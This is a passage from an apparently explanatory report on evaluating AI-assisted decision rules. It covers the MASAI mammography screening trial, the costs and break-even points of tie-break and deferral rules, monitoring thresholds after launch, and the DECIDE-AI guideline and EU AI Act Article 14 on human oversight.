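The designers accepted a single reader for most women because, in earlier studies of stored images, about 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If screening finds five cancers per 1,000 women, only about 0.5 to 0.65 of those five would be in examinations that lose their second reader.

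The hospital's image archive randomly assigned each examination to the AI group or the control group after the images had been taken. The women and the staff who took the images did not know which group each examination was in, but the radiologists did. Before each reading session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group they would read for. This prevented them from choosing the group they preferred, though the same 16 radiologists worked in both.

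The safety analysis covered about 40,000 women in each group.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The detection rate was 1.2 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.0 to 1.5), just short of statistical significance. The difference was clearer in the complete trial of 105,915 women. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51), with no significant increase in false alarms.

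Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused illness. Of the 41 extra cancers in the safety analysis, 22 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after screening has found nothing, either between rounds or within two years of the last one. A rule that saved work by missing dangerous cancers should increase this number.

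*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just inside that limit. Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial supports the claim that the rule is not much worse than double reading on this outcome, but does not establish that it is better.

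Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If all of these would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, the interval cancer rate should have fallen by about the same amount. It fell by 0.21 per 1,000, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a 95% interval from a fall of 0.70 to a rise of 0.28. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms during the follow-up. Finding them early may still save lives if they would have grown later, but some may never have needed treatment. The number of cancers found in later screening rounds would help distinguish these possibilities.

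Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If the interval cancer rate had been 1.76 in both groups, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, including any that did not need finding. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

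Randomisation makes it possible to attribute the overall differences to the rule as a whole. Almost all of the saving in work comes from the number of readings the rule assigns. Every woman's scan is read once and a tenth are read a second time, an average of 1.1 readings instead of two. This is a reduction of 45%, close to the 44.3% measured in the safety analysis. Radiologists could have affected this figure only slightly, for example by asking for more meetings about difficult cases.

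The increase in detection depended on what radiologists did, but the trial cannot show which part of the rule caused it. The marks may have drawn attention to small tumours. A high score may have made radiologists look harder, or the instruction about the top 1% may have led them to recall women they would otherwise have cleared. Radiologists may also take more care when they read alone than when they expect a colleague to check. A low score could make them look less carefully, and the gains among women with high scores could hide some cancers missed among women with low scores.

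Lång and colleagues did not run the software on the control group's examinations. If they had, without showing radiologists the scores, they could have compared the groups at each level of risk. Among examinations with scores from 1 to 9, for instance, they could have checked whether one radiologist who knew the score found as many cancers as two who did not. To separate the effect of the marks from that of the score, a trial would need another randomised group, in which the score determines how many radiologists read the images but the radiologists see neither the score nor the marks.

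The results also come from one reading unit, with mostly experienced radiologists, one type of mammography machine and one version of the software. A hospital where only one radiologist reads each mammogram would save no second readings by adopting the rule, so it would need evidence from a trial that used single reading as the comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* includes a study with that comparison, the AI-STREAM cohort in Korea, but it was not randomised. Radiologists in that study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it. The review also calculates an average over MASAI, AI-STREAM and a Swedish study that replaced one of two radiologists with AI, but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

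## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

Before they saw any results, the MASAI researchers decided how many extra interval cancers they would accept. An organisation testing its own rule needs to do the same, because once the results are known, someone can nearly always find a standard that the rule meets. It should write down what the rule has to beat, how much harm each kind of error does, how large a gain or loss must be to matter, and how much worse any one group may fare.

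### What the rule has to beat

The test compares the rule with whatever the organisation would do without it, and whether the rule looks better can depend on what that is. On average across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the tie-break rule is about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a person advised by the model, but no more accurate than the model alone. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) compares the same rule with a majority vote among people on six datasets, where the rule was up to 10 percentage points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

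A tie-break rule that calls a second doctor for 34% of scans needs 1.34 readings per scan. This adds work in a clinic where one doctor reads each scan with the model's advice, but saves work in a clinic that already uses several readers. For example, if two doctors read every scan and a third settles the 30% on which they disagree, the clinic needs 2.3 readings per scan, and the rule would cut that by 42%.

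### The price of a correct decision

Berger and colleagues note that organisations must weigh the extra judgements against the gain in accuracy, but they do not put a price on either. The following calculation uses their averages but is not theirs. In 10,000 cases, a gain of 3.5 percentage points is 350 more correct decisions. The person and the model disagree in 34% of cases, so the rule needs 3,400 extra judgements, or about 10 for each additional correct decision.

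If a judgement costs €10, the extra work costs €34,000, and the rule pays for itself only if a mistake costs more than about €97. For a website sorting reviews, where a mistake might cost €20, the 350 decisions are worth €7,000, so the rule costs more than it saves. For a hospital where a mistake costs €1,000, they are worth €350,000. If only senior staff at €30 a judgement may break ties, the break-even cost of a mistake rises to €291.

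The same calculation gives very different answers for individual tasks.

| Task | Extra judgements per 10,000 cases | Correct decisions gained | Judgements per decision gained | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten datasets | 3,400 | 350 | 10 | €97 |
| Rearrest of offenders | 3,800 | 583 | 7 | €65 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 2,000 | 223 | 9 | €90 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 2,500 | 113 | 22 | €221 |
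| Sentiment of beer reviews | 3,000 | 27 | 111 | €1,111 |

These figures weight all errors equally, which is seldom right. Berger and colleagues report that the tie-break rule detected more of the positive cases in all ten datasets, but correctly cleared more of the negative ones in only five. Suppose that half of the 10,000 cases are positive, and that the rule detects 80% of these instead of 70% but clears 74% of the negative cases instead of 77%. That makes 500 fewer misses and 150 more false alarms, again a net gain of 350 correct decisions. If a miss costs €100 and a false alarm €400, the rule saves €50,000 on misses but loses €60,000 on false alarms. The organisation is €10,000 worse off, even before paying for the extra judgements.

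### The smallest gain and the largest loss

When all errors cost about the same, the prices also determine the smallest gain worth having:

smallest gain = extra judgements per case × cost of a judgement ÷ cost of an error

For expert endoscopists, with €10 for a judgement and €200 for an error, this is 0.20 × 10 ÷ 200, or one percentage point. Berger and colleagues happened to use one point as the smallest difference of practical importance for every dataset. They estimated the experts' gain at 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.5 and a 97% probability that it exceeded one point. A hospital that required a 95% probability would adopt the rule, but one that required the whole interval to lie above one point would reject it. Both standards are reasonable, so the hospital has to choose one in advance. For the non-experts, the probability that the gain exceeded one point was only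 57%, although the rule was very likely better by some amount.

A rule meant to save work may be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. The organisation then sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy it will accept, and adopts the rule only if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. In the earlier deferral example, the clinic saved 700 readings per 1,000 scans, which is €7,000 at €10 each. If an error costs €1,000, seven extra errors would cancel the saving, so the margin should be no more than 0.7 percentage points.

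Such a small margin requires a large trial. If accuracy is 88% and the procedures don't really differ, the trial needs about 34,000 scans in each group for an 80% chance of excluding a loss of 0.7 points. A margin of two points reduces that to about 4,100, but it allows 20 extra errors per 1,000 scans, so the clinic would accept a loss of up to €20,000 to save €7,000. A replay needs fewer scans than a trial because it applies both procedures to the same ones, so a clinic that can't run the trial may have to rely on that weaker evidence and say so.

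Limits for subgroups should be realistic. Under Donahue and colleagues' assumptions, a rule that beats both the person and the model overall cannot also beat the person in every group, so an organisation that demands improvement in every group will reject every such rule. It could instead require that no group's accuracy falls by more than two points. With 200 cases from a group under each procedure and accuracy of about 85%, the 95% interval for the difference is about seven points either way, which is far too wide to check that limit. The plan should specify what to do in that case. The clinic might keep the old procedure for that group until it has enough cases, or accept the risk and record who accepted it.

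### What ends a validation

A validation covers a particular model, display, staff and mix of cases. When one of these changes, some of the evidence usually still applies, so the organisation can often repeat one step instead of the whole validation.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | First step to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Judgements that staff made without seeing any model | Calibration and replay with the new scores, then a short silent run |
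| New interface | The model's calibration | An experiment with the new display |
| New staff | The model's calibration | Unaided judgements by the new staff on stored cases |
| Changed base rate | Detection and clearance rates, if the cases are otherwise similar | Recalculation at the new base rate |
| Staff have learnt the rule | The model's calibration | Comparison with cases decided under the old procedure |

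Even a small change to the interface is a reason to test again. Noti and Chen's participants accepted far more of the same algorithm's advice when they saw it on only some cases rather than all.

New staff can increase or reduce the tie-break rule's advantage over advice. For predicting rearrest, Berger and colleagues found that the rule beat advice by 11.5 points when the first person was a low performer and by 0.4 points when that person was a high performer. In the larger skin cancer study, the rule had no advantage with low performers and an 8.4-point advantage with high performers. Some of this reversal may be due to chance in how the dermatologists were sorted into the two groups. Still, a hospital that replaces its trainees with consultants can't tell in advance whether the rule's advantage will grow or shrink.

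When the base rate changes, evaluators can recalculate accuracy without running a new test. In the example with 10,000 cases, the tie-break rule detects 10 percentage points more of the positive cases and clears 3 points fewer of the negative ones. Its overall accuracy is 3.5 points higher when half of the cases are positive, about the same when 23% are, and 1.7 points lower when 10% are.

### A newer model with the same people

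Agarwal and colleagues measured their response curve with GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. They have since estimated what would happen if the fact-checkers worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They had the new model score 5,000 of the statements and combined those scores with the 2024 curve, without another experiment on people.

| Model and source of its score | Model alone | People see the score and decide everything | Best deferral rule | Share left to people |
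|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word probabilities (as in the experiment) | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked for a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked for a probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The deferral rule's gain over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points with GPT-4o (first row) to 0.4 with Sol (last row), according to the paper's unrounded figures. With Sol, people still decide about one statement in seven, but most of those statements have scores near the edge of the range where people do better than the model, so deferring them gains little. Per 10,000 statements, the rule needed 4,550 human judgements with GPT-4o to gain 230 correct decisions, or about 20 judgements for each. With Sol, it would need 1,390 judgements to gain 40, or about 35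 for each. A firm willing to pay for 20 judgements per extra correct decision might not pay for 35.

Part of the drop in the share left to people comes from a change of method. The experiment used the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false", but the researchers asked Sol to state a probability. When both models use the same method and neither has web search, the share falls from 33.2% to 14.2%.

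The middle column matters more to a firm whose staff see the score and make every decision. This arrangement was 0.8 points better than the model alone with GPT-4o, but would be 3.4 points worse than the model alone with Sol and web search. Because the firm's accuracy would still have risen from 74% to 83%, it would notice the loss only if it compared its staff with the new model working alone.

All of this assumes that people's response curve has not changed, so that people shown a score of 0.5 from Sol are right as often as people shown 0.5 from GPT-4o. Between July and September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference between the curves of two groups of participants (p = 0.28), but both groups used the same model. The assumption is hardest to defend for the last row. In the experiment, people could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so much of people's private information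 probably came from searching. If Sol's score is still uncertain after its own search, people who read the same pages may have little to add, and the estimated gain of 0.4 points would then be too high.

A firm could test this by having people judge only the statements the new model would leave to them. A gain of 0.4 points overall means people are about three points more accurate than Sol on those statements, and confirming a lead that small takes about 2,000 judgements.

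Measuring the gain would also take more reliable reference answers. The researchers reviewed 20 of the statements that Sol appeared to get wrong and found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12. If that proportion holds for all of Sol's apparent errors, about 8% of the statements have an unreliable reference answer, which is 20 times the gain that the firm is trying to measure. As models improve, more of their apparent errors will probably be faults in the reference answers, so a validator has to put more resources into getting those answers right.

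### What to watch after launch

A new model version, display or job description should trigger a retest whatever the current figures are. The other changes happen gradually, so the organisation needs measures with thresholds that trigger a retest. The table gives an example for a clinic that reads 500 scans a month under the tie-break rule, gets results equal to the average across Berger and colleagues' datasets, and pays €10 for each judgement and €200 for each error.

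| Measure | In validation | Threshold for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| First reader and model disagree | 34% | Below 28% or above 40% in any month |
| Scans scored about 0.8 that prove positive | 80% | Below 73% or above 87% of 300 such scans |
| Tie-breakers are right, in audited cases | 62% | Below 55% of 200 audited cases |
| Base rate | 50% | Below 36% |

The first two thresholds are three standard errors from the expected value. With ten such measures a month, these limits would raise a false alarm about once every three years. Limits at two standard errors would raise one about every other month, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. A fall in disagreement deserves attention even though it saves money, because if the model's accuracy has stayed the same, first readers may have learnt to guess its answer.

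The other two thresholds are based on the value of the rule. If tie-breakers are right in only about 52% of disagreements, the rule is no better than having the model advise one person, so a threshold of 55% gives a little warning before accuracy falls that far. The base-rate threshold is 36% because at that point the gain falls below the 1.7 points needed to justify the extra judgements.

None of these measures directly tests whether the rule still helps. To test that, the clinic can keep using the old procedure for a random 10% of scans. After 10,000 scans, the difference in accuracy between the two procedures has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 3.5-point gain from no gain. With a gain of that size, the old procedure would produce about 35 more wrong decisions on its 1,000 scans than the new one would. The clinic could reasonably stop the comparison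 after the first year and restart it when another measure crosses its threshold.

### What DECIDE-AI and Article 14 ask for

In medicine, the most relevant guideline is DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI system affects the care of real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) drew it up with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Several of its 27 items concern how people use the system. Researchers should report who makes the final decision and how they make it, how often clinicians used the system, and how their performance changed with experience. They should also report how far clinicians agreed with the system, why they departed from it and whether it changed their minds. Finally, they should report every modification to the system during the study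 and any change in outcomes that followed.

A study that reported all this would give a validator much of what they need. But the checklist covers only reporting, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it does not show that a study used good methods. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* still used it to rate the quality of six studies. Researchers can satisfy the item on agreement without finding out whether clinicians were right when they departed from the system's advice. A comparison group is optional because early studies are usually too small to prove a benefit. The experts also dropped two proposed items on health economics, which were the lowest-rated on the first list, so a study can follow DECIDE-AI without reporting any costs.

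Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Its first paragraph, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

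The article does not specify how much over-reliance is too much or explicitly require measuring it, so a provider might argue that a warning in the manual is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act's focus on providers, because over-reliance also depends on design and the work setting, and examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. The best legal argument for behavioural evidence probably rests on the word "effectively". A bank whose loan officers catch few planted errors would find it hard to claim that they oversee its model effectively, even if they have read the warnings.

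The law sets a combination rule for remote biometric identification. Under the fifth paragraph of *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. An exception applies in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate. Like the tie-break rule, this rule depends on independent errors. If each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the second person confirms half of the false matches that fooled the first, 5% get past both. Separate checking stops one person from copying the other, but both can still make the same error when two faces look alike to everyone.

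The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives guidance on Article 14. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page includes the amendments of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in the National Law Review in July 2026. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by their use, including credit scoring, and the later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.
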